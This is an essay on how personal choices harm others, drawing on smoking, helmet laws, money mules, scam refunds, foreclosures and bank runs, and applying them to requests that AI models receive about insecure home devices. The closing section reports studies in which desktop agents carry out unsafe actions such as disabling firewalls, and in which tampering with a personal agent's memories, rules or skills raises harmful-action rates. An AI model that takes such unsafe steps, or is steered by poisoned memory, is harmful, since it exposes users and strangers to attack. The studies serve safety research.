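Smoking harms other people in two ways that are easy to confuse, and the first is physical. *Worldwide Burden of Disease from Exposure to Second-Hand Smoke* (Öberg, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2011) attributed about 603,000 deaths in 2004 to other people's smoke. More than a quarter of the dead were children, and a baby can't agree to live with a smoker as an adult might.

Indoor smoking bans reduce the harm from secondhand smoke without banning cigarettes. People can still smoke where nobody else has to breathe the smoke. Changing the password on an insecure camera works in much the same way, because it reduces the risk to other people while letting the owner keep using the camera.

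The second kind of harm is financial. Smokers get ill more often, and everyone who pays for health insurance or public hospitals shares the cost. But smokers also tend to die younger, so they draw less in pensions and spend less time in nursing homes. *The Taxes of Sin* (Manning, Keeler and colleagues, 1989) added up these effects for the United States and estimated that each pack cost other people about 15 cents in 1986 dollars. Cigarette taxes averaged 37 cents a pack, which more than covered that cost, but taxes on alcohol covered only about half of what drinking cost others.

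These figures are out of date. Federal tax alone has been about a dollar a pack since 2009, and medical care has changed a great deal. The total also depends heavily on how much weight economists give to distant savings, because the pension payments that smokers die too early to collect would have come decades after they bought the cigarettes. Manning and colleagues treated harm within a smoker's family as the smoker's own cost, so the 15-cent figure excludes most of the damage from second-hand smoke.

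The method also counts an early death as a saving for everyone else, which is correct as an account of who pays whom. But few people would find second-hand smoke acceptable even if smokers' shorter retirements saved taxpayers a lot of money. The person who breathes in the smoke could still object to being harmed, and so could the owner of a website attacked through other people's insecure devices.

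### Motorcycle helmets and the public-cost argument

A rider without a helmet puts almost nobody else in physical danger, but the danger to the rider is considerable. *Helmets for Preventing Injury in Motorcycle Riders* (Liu, Ivers and colleagues, 2008) estimated that a helmet lowers the risk of death in a crash by about 42% and of head injury by about 69%. Supporters of helmet laws who don't want to sound paternalistic therefore often appeal to the cost to others. Injured riders need ambulances, surgery and sometimes decades of care, and these supporters argue that because other people pay for much of it, they should have a say in whether riders wear helmets.

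A federal court in Massachusetts accepted this argument in *Simon v. Sargent* (1972). The judges wrote that after a crash "society picks the person up off the highway", takes them to a public hospital and may have to support their family. They did not understand how a rider could think the risk concerned only the rider. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision.

But the argument applies to nearly everything. Skiing, eating badly, sitting all day and climbing a ladder can all lead to bills that other people share. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Davids* (1968), a Michigan court struck down a helmet law, objecting that the state's reasoning would also justify making car drivers wear seat belts. That example is less persuasive now that most people accept seat belt laws, but the judges were right about where the argument would lead.

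Effects on other people can also weigh against helmet laws. *Donorcycles* (Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Moore, 2011) estimated that each death of a rider without a helmet prevents or delays up to 0.33 deaths among people waiting for organ transplants. If only effects on others mattered, this would be a reason to ride without a helmet. Hardly anyone would accept it as one, which suggests that concern for the rider is a larger part of the case for helmet laws than their defenders admit.

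A defender could set a threshold so that only large and likely costs count, which would exclude the ladder. But that wouldn't explain why the rider must wear a helmet instead of paying for the extra risk. Florida lets riders over 21 go without one if they carry at least $10,000 of medical insurance. That is far too little to treat a serious brain injury, but the approach makes sense because the rider can pay the bill if that is the only objection. Payment works less well for infections and attacks, because the victims never agreed to accept harm in exchange for money.

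Of the five device requests, only the offline computer would require an objection based on public cost. If that objection were accepted, no choice about a computer would be private. The case against the camera doesn't depend on public cost.

### Health certificates for computers

Writers on computer security have borrowed from public health for years. The New Republic's *What You Don't Know About Internet Security Will Definitely Hurt You* compares computer users to Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary. She carried typhoid without feeling ill, and in 1906 an investigator connected her to outbreaks in several households. Health officials isolated her for three years and released her on condition that she stop cooking. She didn't believe she was a carrier, and other work paid less, so she went back to cooking.

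The owner of a hijacked device is more like Mary Mallon, who spread typhoid without being ill herself, than like someone who skips a vaccine, because an unvaccinated person can catch measles too. Her case also shows that a warning achieves little if the person doesn't believe it and would lose their livelihood by obeying it. The article concludes that the makers of insecure software should be liable, since society can't isolate millions of device owners as it isolated Mallon.

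In October 2010 Scott Charney, a Microsoft vice president, proposed handling computer security more like public health. He argued that an unprotected computer endangers others just as an unvaccinated person does, and that someone should check the health of consumers' devices before they get full internet access. A "health certificate" could show that a computer had security software and the latest updates, according to TechSpot. Charney preferred voluntary action, but thought governments should step in if it failed.

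The plan works poorly for the five requests. It would be hardest on the laptop, whose risk to others is the least certain of the four connected cases. The laptop would fail the check as soon as it missed an update, even if it had no infection and its owner planned to install the update on Saturday. The camera might pass, because a certificate about software and updates wouldn't cover whether the factory password had been changed. The bandwidth-sharing app would probably pass too, since its user installed it on purpose. The offline computer would rightly never need a certificate.

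In his column *The Plan to Quarantine Infected Computers* (2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier gave four conditions for a successful quarantine. People must be able to recognize the infection, the separation must hold, the quarantined group must be a small part of the population, and the benefits must exceed the costs. He thought a quarantine of computers could often meet these conditions on private networks, such as a university's, where the owner can decide who connects. On the open internet, somebody would have to decide how much infection is too much and hear appeals from people who were cut off unfairly.

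Schneier also worried that once providers can exclude infected computers, they could exclude healthy ones without the latest updates, and he asked whether someone might have a legitimate reason not to update. The film industry would want to exclude people it suspected of piracy. Some users depend on the internet for emergency calls or medical devices. He still thought public health was the right way to look at the problem.

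Charney (2011), in *Advancing the Idea of Collective Action to Improve Internet Security and Privacy*, answered that contracts and laws should limit the checks to device health, and that excluded users should still be able to make emergency calls, as they can on a locked phone. He also described a milder version, in which a bank's customers sign up for a program that warns them if their security software is out of date and suggests a fix. This gives customers useful information when they care about security and takes nothing away from people who decline, but it would reach fewer careless users.

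### Public cybersecurity

The legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan and the computer scientist Fred Schneider developed a broader version of the idea. Their slides from a 2009 talk, *A Legal Framework for Cybersecurity*, linked software updates to herd immunity and suggested that governments could encourage or force people to take steps that benefit everyone. They set out the full argument in *Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (2011). Schneider, Sedenberg and Mulligan restated it in *Public Cybersecurity and Rationalizing Information Sharing* (2016).

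Under the doctrine, security is a public good: one person's benefit leaves no less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone. People underinvest in such goods, so policy should focus on producing security and managing its absence, and less on deterring criminals. Policy may restrict what individuals do only if the restriction helps the group. The doctrine does not support punishing people because they deserve it.

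This is an attractive way to think about the camera's owner, because a health department can ask a patient to stay home without showing that the patient did anything wrong. The doctrine is less favorable to victims. Schneider and colleagues would not focus on compensating them, because public health doesn't compensate people for catching a disease and because restitution, in their view, is efficient only if attacks are rare.

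The 2009 slides also raise the problem that some people are seriously harmed by doing what was good for the group, which is usually missing from security advice. The United States has a program to compensate people injured by vaccines. The laptop's owner has nothing similar if an update breaks software they need for work, so they have a better excuse for hesitating than a patient does.

### Where the comparison fails

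Health officials can measure far more than security experts can. The CDC can report 6,943 measles cases, while estimates for the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets range from one million to four million devices. In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) point out that the field hasn't agreed on whether its "population" is users, devices, accounts or whole organizations. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2025), nobody knows how far successful attacks would fall if spending on antivirus software rose. Without such figures, nobody can calculate a threshold for updates as epidemiologists do for measles vaccination.

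Dykstra and Yurcik note that people can wipe and restart an infected machine, which lets them try out remedies quickly. Patients can't be reset this way, so a mistaken decision to help with the laptop may be easier to reverse than a skipped vaccine, at least for the device. Wiping the laptop doesn't restore the time that the victim of an attack has lost.

The most important difference between disease and cybercrime is that criminals choose what to do. Charney conceded that human viruses aren't malicious, and EastWest Institute's *The Internet Health Model for Cybersecurity* notes that they "don't attack on purpose". Schneier described malware as an intelligent and malicious infectious disease. He expected that if a whole country quarantined infected computers, malware writers would design malware to evade the quarantine.

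The malware on the XCPE streaming boxes didn't load until Google's tests, which served as a kind of health certificate, were over. Bacteria can become resistant to a drug through chance and selection, but they can't anticipate an inspection and wait for it to end.

Herd immunity also gives less protection against malware, because attackers can design it to search for vulnerable devices. Measles spreads through ordinary contact, so an unvaccinated child surrounded by immune people may never be exposed. Suppose 500,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion traditional addresses lead to vulnerable devices, and an infected camera tries 100 addresses every second for a day. It would make 8.64 million attempts and find about 1,000 vulnerable devices. With an *R* of 1,000, the share of devices that must be secured to stop the spread, 1 − 1/*R*, is 99.9%. Securing 95%, which would stop measles, would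 still let each infected device find about 50 more.

These numbers are invented, and in practice other infected devices would reach many of the targets first. Criminals can also search for targets from their own computers, without the infection passing from device to device. A secure camera therefore does little to protect the insecure camera next door, so herd immunity is the wrong reason to give an owner for securing one. It is still a good precaution, and its main benefit to strangers is that criminals can't use the camera against them.

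Schneider and colleagues reply that the attacker's intelligence matters less than critics think. They argue that germs adapt too, and that prevention works regardless of motive, as a condom protects against HIV whether or not the other person means to pass it on. This is right about simple precautions, since a strong password keeps out an automated scan whatever its operator wants. It is much less convincing for certificates and quarantines, which give criminals a known test to pass. The same is true of any fixed list of safe devices, including one that an assistant might use to decide which streaming boxes to help with.

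## Comparable cases in finance

Fraudsters look for gaps in a bank's controls much as malware writers look for gaps in a quarantine, so finance is a closer comparison than health in at least that respect. Figures on harm are often better too, because the harm is usually a recorded sum of money.

| Choice | Who else bears the harm, and how | How likely the harm is | Does the person know? | Usual rule |
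|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving** | Other road users, through crashes | Low per trip, but it adds up | Usually | Compulsory insurance for harm to others |
| **Lending out a bank account** | Fraud victims, whose money passes through it | Close to certain | Often not | A crime for people who know or suspect |
| **Paying a scammer** | Banks and their other customers, through refunds | High where banks must refund | No | Banks refund most of the loss |
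| **Borrowing too much for a house** | Neighbors, through lower house prices | Low in good times, higher in a slump | Rarely | Lenders check income |
| **Joining a bank run** | Other depositors, through the bank's collapse | High once many people join | Usually | Deposit insurance |

### Car insurance

British drivers must insure against injuring other people or damaging their property, but they don't have to insure their own cars. If a driver with only this minimum cover skids into a parked van, the insurer pays to repair the van and the driver pays for their own bumper. Nearly every American state also requires cover for harm to others. These laws roughly follow the distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others.

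The distinction has exceptions. New York, for example, also requires coverage for the driver's own medical bills. A bank that lends money for a car usually requires insurance on the car itself, because the bank would lose money too.

Compulsory car insurance exists because a careless driver can easily do more damage than they could ever pay for. Insurance gives the victim someone to collect from and lets people go on driving. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau can compensate a victim even if the driver had no insurance or drove off. Insurers fund the bureau, so careful drivers pay for some of the damage that others do.

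But this kind of insurance leaves out part of the harm. When a careless driver and a careful driver crash, the careless driver's insurer pays for the other car. The careful driver owes nothing, although the crash would not have happened if he or she had stayed at home. Each extra driver, even a careful one, therefore tends to raise other people's accident costs.

Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, estimated the size of this effect from average insurance premiums and claims in American states over several years. In California, a typical additional driver raised other drivers' total insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the model. The effect seemed small in states with little traffic. The range is wide and the journal printed an erratum in 2007, so these figures are better treated as rough estimates.

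If California has about 20 million drivers, even the higher figure comes to less than a fiftieth of a cent per driver, which is too little for anyone to notice or sue over. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic proposed a large tax on driving, according to Econlib (2006). Such a tax would make drivers pay for the cost they add without treating them as wrongdoers, which also seems a reasonable attitude to the owner of an ageing laptop.

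Trucks can harm other drivers without those drivers knowing it. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Chu, in *The Accident Externality from Trucking*, found that an extra truck raises the risk of collisions between two cars at an even higher rate than it raises the risk of collisions involving trucks. Perhaps drivers brake or change lanes to get away from the truck. Two motorists who collide this way would probably blame each other. A truck that drives in one zip code for a year also adds 48 cents to the annual premium of each new policyholder there.

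### Money mules

A money mule is someone who moves stolen money through their own bank account for a criminal, often for a fee. The money may stay there for no more than 15 minutes, according to *Following the Fraud*, a paper from RUSI, a British security think tank. By the time the victim complains, the payment records lead to the mule.

A user who rents out a home internet connection is in a similar position. Both people give up little by letting strangers use something of theirs, and this makes it harder to find out who committed a crime.

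Muling is common. British firms identified more than 225,000 mules in 2024, up 23% in a year, according to regulators' figures that Rolfe reported in *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports just over 13,000 cases in the first half of 2026, up 69% from a year earlier. Cifas, a fraud prevention service, counts only the cases filed in its own database, which probably explains most of the gap between the two figures. People under 30 accounted for 57% of its cases.

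*Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British government, uses an FBI classification that sorts mules by what they know. Complicit mules know that the money is criminal. Witting mules suspect it, or ignore obvious warning signs, and carry on. Unwitting mules have no idea.

Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes a similar distinction. Handling stolen money is money laundering only if the person knows or suspects that it comes from crime. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a case under an earlier law, the Court of Appeal decided that suspecting something means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true, and that a vague feeling of unease isn't enough. Complicit and witting mules can therefore both be guilty, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, but unwitting mules have not committed the offense.

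People who are tricked into acting as money mules can still lose their bank accounts. Which?'s *5 signs your loved one is a money mule* explains that banks and police consider whether somebody was tricked. But a bank has to stop stolen money from moving through an account even if its owner didn't know it was stolen. Some of the unwitting mules Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed had lost accounts and then struggled to find jobs or housing, because other organizations could see a fraud marker against their names.

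Arrests are much less common than money muling. Thirty-six police forces in England and Wales arrested 8,956 adults under 30 for money laundering in the five years to January 2025, according to Cardiff University's *Most money laundering arrests involve people under the age of 30* (2026). That is about 1,800 a year, and not all of those arrested were mules.

The mules interviewed also made a mistake that matters for the device requests: they judged the offer by their own safety and their trust in the person asking, without considering whose money it was. Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed only nine mules, all unwitting, so they may not be typical. In a separate survey of people willing to move money for others, though, 80% of the muling had started with a request from someone the person knew. Participants in the research suggested that awareness campaigns should talk less about crime and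 more about losing a bank account or being unable to get a mortgage.

Someone who wants the bandwidth-sharing app could make the same mistake by asking only whether it is safe for their phone. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a stranger has hardly any honest reason to need someone else's bank account, while some customers of proxy services just want to compare prices in another country. Knowing that criminals sometimes use a service also differs from suspecting that a particular payment is stolen. A suspicion test would probably excuse many users of these apps, but an owner who keeps the app running after a credible report of fraud through their own connection closely resembles a witting mule.

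### Refunds for people who pay scammers

Mules mostly receive money that a victim has sent willingly. In an authorized push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, for example by posing as a builder or selling a car that doesn't exist. Because the customer made the payment, British banks used to have some grounds to argue that the customer was responsible for the loss.

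Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund most scam payments made within the UK. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but the Payment Systems Regulator (2023) limited this to four failures: ignoring the bank's warnings, reporting the scam late, not answering reasonable questions, and not cooperating over a police report. Vulnerable customers get the refund even if they were negligent. The bank has to prove the negligence, according to a statement quoted in ClearScore's *APP scam reimbursement*.

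Banks can also deduct up to £100 from a refund, unless the customer is vulnerable. The regulator had planned to make them refund up to £415,000 per claim, but set the limit at £85,000 after hearing concerns that a higher limit could bankrupt payment firms (Payment Systems Regulator, 2024).

In the first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money in claims that qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. When international transfers and other payments outside the rules are included, Britons lost £316 million (coincidentally the same figure) in the first half of 2026 and got back 65% of it, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

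Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rules that made banks pay than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The extra work cost banks between £44 million and £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

The biggest change was at banks that received a lot of stolen money. They had not previously been liable for it, and now they owed half. The five with the worst records for incoming scam payments cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the best records cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm said the cost of refunds prompted a review by its chief executive, after which it introduced new technology and checks. Anderson and Moore saw the same pattern in cash machine fraud, where British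 banks seemed to take less care because customers bore the loss.

Some of the improvement at the worst banks would probably have happened anyway, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one. The rules also began everywhere at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected banks for comparison. The banks' trade association, UK Finance, replied that refunds were "not stopping fraud" and that reported losses rose 19% in 2025. The two sets of figures are compatible, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, which can be more than a year after the payment. But its figure for the first half of 2026 was 22% higher than a year earlier, so the early success may not have lasted.

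Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million. Frontier Economics thinks the general growth of cryptocurrency explains at least part of the second increase.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become careless because someone else would pay. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, and it could not have made the rest careless.

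Refunds also change who bears the harm. A customer who ignores a warning and sends £1,000 to a fake builder used to risk mostly their own money. Now two banks lose up to £500 each, which they may eventually recover from other customers. This resembles the public-cost argument for motorcycle helmets and has the same weakness. The cost falls on others because lawmakers decided to share it, and the customer has not attacked anyone. Sharing the cost justifies modest conditions, such as a warning or a delay before a suspicious payment, but not a bank veto over everything a customer buys.

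### Foreclosures

Sharing a loss between banks is a deliberate policy, but house prices can spread one household's loss to its neighbors without anyone deciding that they should bear it. Suppose a family buys a house with a loan it can't afford. If the family stops paying, the lender can foreclose, which means taking the house and selling it. The family accepted the risk of losing its home, and the lender accepted the risk of not being fully repaid, but the neighbors had no part in the agreement.

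In *Forced Sales and House Prices*, Campbell, Giglio and Pathak (2011) used every house sale in Massachusetts over about 20 years to measure how foreclosures affect neighbors. The foreclosed houses themselves sold for 27% less on average than other houses. A local factory closing can cause both foreclosures and falling prices on the same street, so to measure the effect on neighbors, the researchers compared sales shortly after a nearby foreclosure with sales shortly before one.

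A foreclosure 0.05 miles away, or about 80 meters, lowered the price of a house by about 1%. Campbell and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the effect appeared within a quarter of a mile and was strongest within a tenth of a mile. A 1% drop is $3,000 on a $300,000 house, so the owners of twenty such houses that close to a foreclosure would together lose $60,000 on paper. The family probably didn't think about this when it signed the mortgage.

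A foreclosure can harm neighbors in two ways. Campbell and colleagues point out that foreclosed houses are often damaged and that lenders want to sell them quickly. Damage such as broken windows directly makes the street less pleasant to live on. A low sale price also gives the next buyer a reason to offer less for the house next door, even if the foreclosed house is undamaged. The 1% estimate doesn't separate these two effects.

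Since 2014, American mortgage lenders have had to check that borrowers can probably repay their loans. The check protects both borrowers' families and their neighbors, and people can still borrow to buy houses.

### Bank runs

A bank run can ruin people even when everyone acts sensibly, whereas a foreclosure usually follows someone's bad decision or bad luck. Banks lend money for years but promise depositors they can withdraw at any time, which works as long as only a few people withdraw at once. Diamond and Dybvig, in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed why that arrangement is useful and why it can collapse.

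Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank. The bank invests the $100,000 in projects that double in value after two years, but return only the original amount if the bank stops them after one. About 25 depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows yet who they will be. To protect them, the bank promises $1,200 to anyone who withdraws early. The others share what is left after two years.

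If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays them $30,000. The other $70,000 stays invested and grows to $140,000. Each of the 75 patient depositors then gets about $1,867, so they have no reason to withdraw early.

But suppose a patient depositor expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank would have to stop all its projects, and its $100,000 would pay only the first 83 people in full. Someone who waited would get nothing, so the prudent choice is to join the queue, and the same reasoning applies to everyone in it. In this example, a depositor does better by running once they expect at least 67 of the others to run.

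Both outcomes are stable, as in Kunreuther and Heal's example of two computers on a network. The run changes who gets what and also reduces the depositors' total from $170,000 to $100,000. The bank's projects were sound, so the expectation of a run was enough to cause the $70,000 loss.

Blaming one depositor for the bank's failure would be odd. Each had a right to their money, and staying out of the queue would have cost them about $1,200 without saving the bank. Punishing withdrawals would also frighten people into withdrawing earlier.

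Deposit insurance works better. If the government credibly promises that patient depositors will get their money even after a run, they have no reason to start one, and the insurer may never have to pay. Anyone can still withdraw whenever they like. In the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 paper, the number of countries with explicit deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87, according to the Cato Institute. But insured depositors care less about what their bank does with the money, so governments also need to supervise banks.

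Insecure devices are harder to deal with than bank runs. Reassuring depositors can stop a run because their fear causes it, but the owner of an insecure camera usually isn't afraid, and no promise to that owner would stop a botnet.

### Harm through prices

When troubled banks and indebted households sell what they own, they lower the price for everyone else who owns the same thing. Economists call an effect on other people that works through prices a pecuniary externality, and they often don't count it as a problem. If one family outbids another for a house, the second family loses out, but the seller gains the extra money. In an ideal market, where people can insure against every risk and borrow freely, no change in prices could help one person without hurting another.

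Mill held a similar view of competition. He wrote that society recognizes no right of "disappointed competitors" to be protected from the suffering of losing, unless the winner used fraud, force or treachery. Without this exception, opening a bakery would count as harming the baker across the street.

Real markets are not ideal, so some price effects make the economy less efficient. Dávila and Korinek (2018), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, distinguish two kinds. (Korinek also separated direct from social alignment, in work with Balwit.) A distributive externality arises when people could not insure themselves against a change in prices. Suppose a slump forces a family to sell its house cheaply to someone with plenty of cash. The buyer gains what the family loses, but the family needed the money far more and would have paid for insurance against the loss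 if any had been available.

A collateral externality arises when the amount people can borrow depends on the price of something they own. Suppose an investor owns $100,000 of shares and has borrowed $48,000 against them from a lender that allows loans of up to half the shares' value. If the price falls by 10%, the shares are worth $90,000 and the limit is $45,000, so the loan is $3,000 too large. The investor has to sell $6,000 of shares to repay enough of the loan, because selling shares also lowers the limit. That leaves $84,000 of shares and a loan of $42,000.

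One such sale hardly affects the market. But if thousands of investors have borrowed in the same way, their sales lower the price again and force others to sell. If each 1% fall in the price leads to forced sales that lower it by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 10% ends up as 20%. Each investor treats the price as fixed when deciding how much to borrow, but borrowers together determine it, as Uribe and Schmitt-Grohé point out in *Financial Frictions and Aggregate Instability*. Investors therefore tend to borrow too much.

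Dávila and Korinek also show that a fire sale, in which people sell in a hurry at low prices, is neither necessary nor sufficient for this sort of inefficiency, so a crash is poor evidence that anyone did wrong. In the foreclosure case, a neighbor who sells for $3,000 less loses money that the buyer gains. But society may also be worse off if the lower price stops other neighbors from refinancing expensive loans.

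### Is a risky investment self-regarding?

By this test, most ordinary investing counts as a risk only to the investor. Someone who puts their savings into a single company may lose everything, but if they have borrowed nothing, a lower price never forces them to sell. Whoever sold them the shares agreed to the deal. Their children may suffer, as the family of Mill's spendthrift did, and that can matter a great deal, but strangers have little to complain about. OpenAI's light treatment of questions about buying a stock therefore seems about right, as does Lasnier and colleagues' decision to class a bet on one investment as a risk to the user.

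When an investor borrows to invest, some of the risk falls on other people. One household's forced sale still has only a tiny effect, and the sensible response is a limit that applies to all borrowers. For example, American rules generally let investors borrow no more than half the price of the shares they buy. A large bank is different because its losses can stop it from lending to healthy businesses. Kreamer's *Credit and Liquidity in the Macroeconomy* models how financial firms can raise their own average returns by taking risks while credit crunches hurt everyone else.

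The danger a choice poses to the person making it is therefore a bad guide to the danger it poses to others. The saver with one stock takes an enormous personal risk but hardly affects anyone else, while a bank can add to a crisis by making a loan that looks quite safe to the bank. The offline computer and the infected streaming box differ in the same way.

The usual excuse for price effects doesn't help the camera's owner, because no buyer gains what an attacked website loses.

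### Charging for insecure devices

A government could in principle make people insure their devices as they insure their cars. If each infected device does $100 in damage to strangers, which is a rough guess, and one household in 500 has a device infected each year, the premium would average 20 cents per household a year. Collecting it would cost more than that, and an insurer would have no good way to tell how much of a loss each of 500,000 cameras had caused.

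The British rule on receiving banks suggests a cheaper arrangement. A bank that receives stolen money doesn't commit the fraud, but it can watch its accounts, and it watched them more closely once it had to pay. Internet providers are in a similar position. Suppose a provider with four million customers had to pay $100 a year into a fund for each infected household on its network. If one household in 500 were infected, the provider would owe $800,000 a year. Halving the infections would save it $400,000, some of which it could spend on quarantine staff. The charge would not require proof of which device attacked which website. The huge differences between similar providers suggest that many could do better.

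Providers would probably pass the charge on to customers, including some whose only devices are an offline computer and a well-kept phone. Criminals would look for devices in countries without the charge, much as British scammers may have turned to international transfers. But the camera's owner could still watch the dog from the office, and someone who needs to delay an update could still do so.

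For bandwidth-sharing apps, the check should be on the proxy companies' customers. Banks have to find out who their customers are and report suspicious payments, which is part of what makes it reasonable for almost anyone to have an account. If proxy companies had to do the same, people could go on renting out their connections with less risk to strangers. Honest customers, such as those comparing prices, could easily prove who they are. Criminals would look for a company that asked fewer questions, so the duty would have to cover the whole trade, including firms that resell connections to one another.

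## What an assistant should do with such requests

Charging internet providers for infections or making proxy companies check their customers would require new laws, but an assistant has to answer the camera's owner now. The right answer depends partly on how much the assistant's help would contribute to an attack, which philosophers discuss as a question of complicity.

### Complicity

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. The criminal who orders an attack commits the wrong. The camera's owner contributes a device to the attack, and an assistant that helped expose the camera contributed to the owner's part in it.

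In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) apply this account to fertility clinics that sell unproven treatments. They consider a contributor complicit if the contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental, and the contributor knows, or is to blame for not knowing, both that they are contributing and what is wrong with the result. The contributor doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aims.

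Many camera owners don't know that a botnet can use an insecure camera to attack others, but an assistant trained on years of news about botnets has this information. The company that trains the assistant decides how it answers and can certainly be to blame, though people disagree about whether software can be.

Kutz puts more weight on intention. Pauer-Studer explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) that Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, whether or not their contribution makes a difference. One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that the company also puts them in land mines. The engineer may dislike the company's aims but is still complicit because he constantly works with it.

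Of the five requests, the bandwidth-sharing app comes closest to this, because its user has a continuing arrangement with a company that sells access to home connections. But the user has no arrangement with the company's criminal customers, so Kutz's principle clearly applies only if the company knowingly serves them.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can sincerely describe their role in a way that leaves out the harm. An AI agent is at risk of doing the same. "I only changed a setting on the router" might accurately describe what it did but omit what the owner of an attacked website would care about.

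Lepora and Goodin's account is more useful for the device requests because it allows for degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarizes the formula from their 2013 book:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how voluntary the help was and how much the helper knew. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution includes how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm in the causal chain, and how easily someone could reverse it. The assistant doesn't share a criminal's purpose in any of the five requests, so only the first product matters, and it is zero if any of its factors is zero. Removing the antivirus program from the offline computer contributes to nobody's wrongdoing, so the assistant bears no blame for it even if it does the whole job itself. Nobody can put reliable numbers on the other cases,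 but the formula is still useful as a list of what to compare.

### Explaining, giving steps and acting

Suppose the camera's owner asks how to watch the dog from the office. An assistant could explain in general terms how people connect to home devices remotely. It could write out the steps for this owner's router and camera. If it has access to the router, it could also change the settings itself.

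A general explanation leaves the owner with most of the work. Tailored steps contribute more to the risk, because some owners would otherwise have given up in the router's menus. If an agent changes the settings, its action is the last step before the whole internet can reach the camera. The agent may also click past a setup screen that asks for a new password, so the owner never sees the manufacturer's only warning.

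The usual defense of helping is that the information is freely available. Router manuals explain how to let in outside connections, so the owner would probably have found the instructions anyway, and the assistant's help isn't essential in Lepora and Goodin's sense. This is a good defense of giving a general explanation, which only saves the owner perhaps a minute of searching.

The defense doesn't entirely remove complicity. *An ethical defense of safer supply* (Krieger, 2026) considers someone who sells a gun to a murderer. The seller is complicit even if the murderer could easily have bought another gun, because this gun was a key ingredient in the murder. The comparison with the camera is imperfect because the seller knows about the murder, while the assistant knows only that criminals look for cameras like this one. But the availability of other guns affects only how much difference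 the sale makes, and the seller has still supplied the murder weapon.

The defense is weakest when the assistant acts as an agent. Instructions in a manual don't open anyone's network until somebody follows them, and here the agent follows them. It is little excuse that the owner could have done it by hand, because that is true of most jobs people give to an agent.

One argument for helping is that a helper's wrong is less serious than the main wrongdoer's. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* examines this argument for doctors whose treatment of one person may endanger others. It accepts that medical morality treats complicity as less serious in at least some cases, but doubts that the difference is large enough to settle the matter. An assistant's blame is probably reduced a lot when it explains how remote access works, and much less when it sets it up.

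Even clear complicity doesn't require the assistant to refuse. Stanbury and colleagues think that complicity always counts against a person to some extent, but that the person may not be blameworthy overall. Complicity does require the person to respond meaningfully, for example by reducing their part in the problem or openly raising concerns. For the camera, setting a new password before opening the connection would be a very good response.

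An agent with access to the camera can have a password manager create and store a new password in seconds, saving the owner the two minutes it would otherwise take. Having this access increases the agent's responsibility, but it also makes the harm easier to avoid.

### Agents on home computers

Agents probably would not think of this. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In one task, the user wanted the agent to improve security by disabling the firewall, which blocks unwanted connections. On average, the models set out to complete a task regardless of safety, feasibility or context 80.8% of the time, and fully carried out the undesirable action 41.3% of the time. Some justified a bad step just by noting that the user had asked for it. Telling the agents to consider the context, or to pause and reflect before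 acting, helped only partly.

The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this behavior, so agents would fail far less often at ordinary jobs. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety (2026)* reports a similar weakness in Claude 4.5 Sonnet when entirely benign instructions lead to harm that becomes apparent only during the work. A user who asks for remote access to a camera could create such a case by accident, because the agent might discover halfway through that the camera still uses its factory password.

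The agent can itself be the insecure device. OpenClaw, a personal agent with full access to its owner's computer, had more than 220,000 installations by early 2026. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, connected it to real email and payment services and tested it with four models. Without tampering, it carried out harmful actions in an average of 24.6% of tests. Tampering with its stored memories, rules of behavior or add-on skills raised the average to between 64% and 74%. With the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 10% to between 33% and 55%.

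*Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports researchers' finding that criminals could exploit nine popular AI platforms to build a botnet. Requests for help installing a personal agent at home may therefore belong on the same list as those about the camera and the streaming box.

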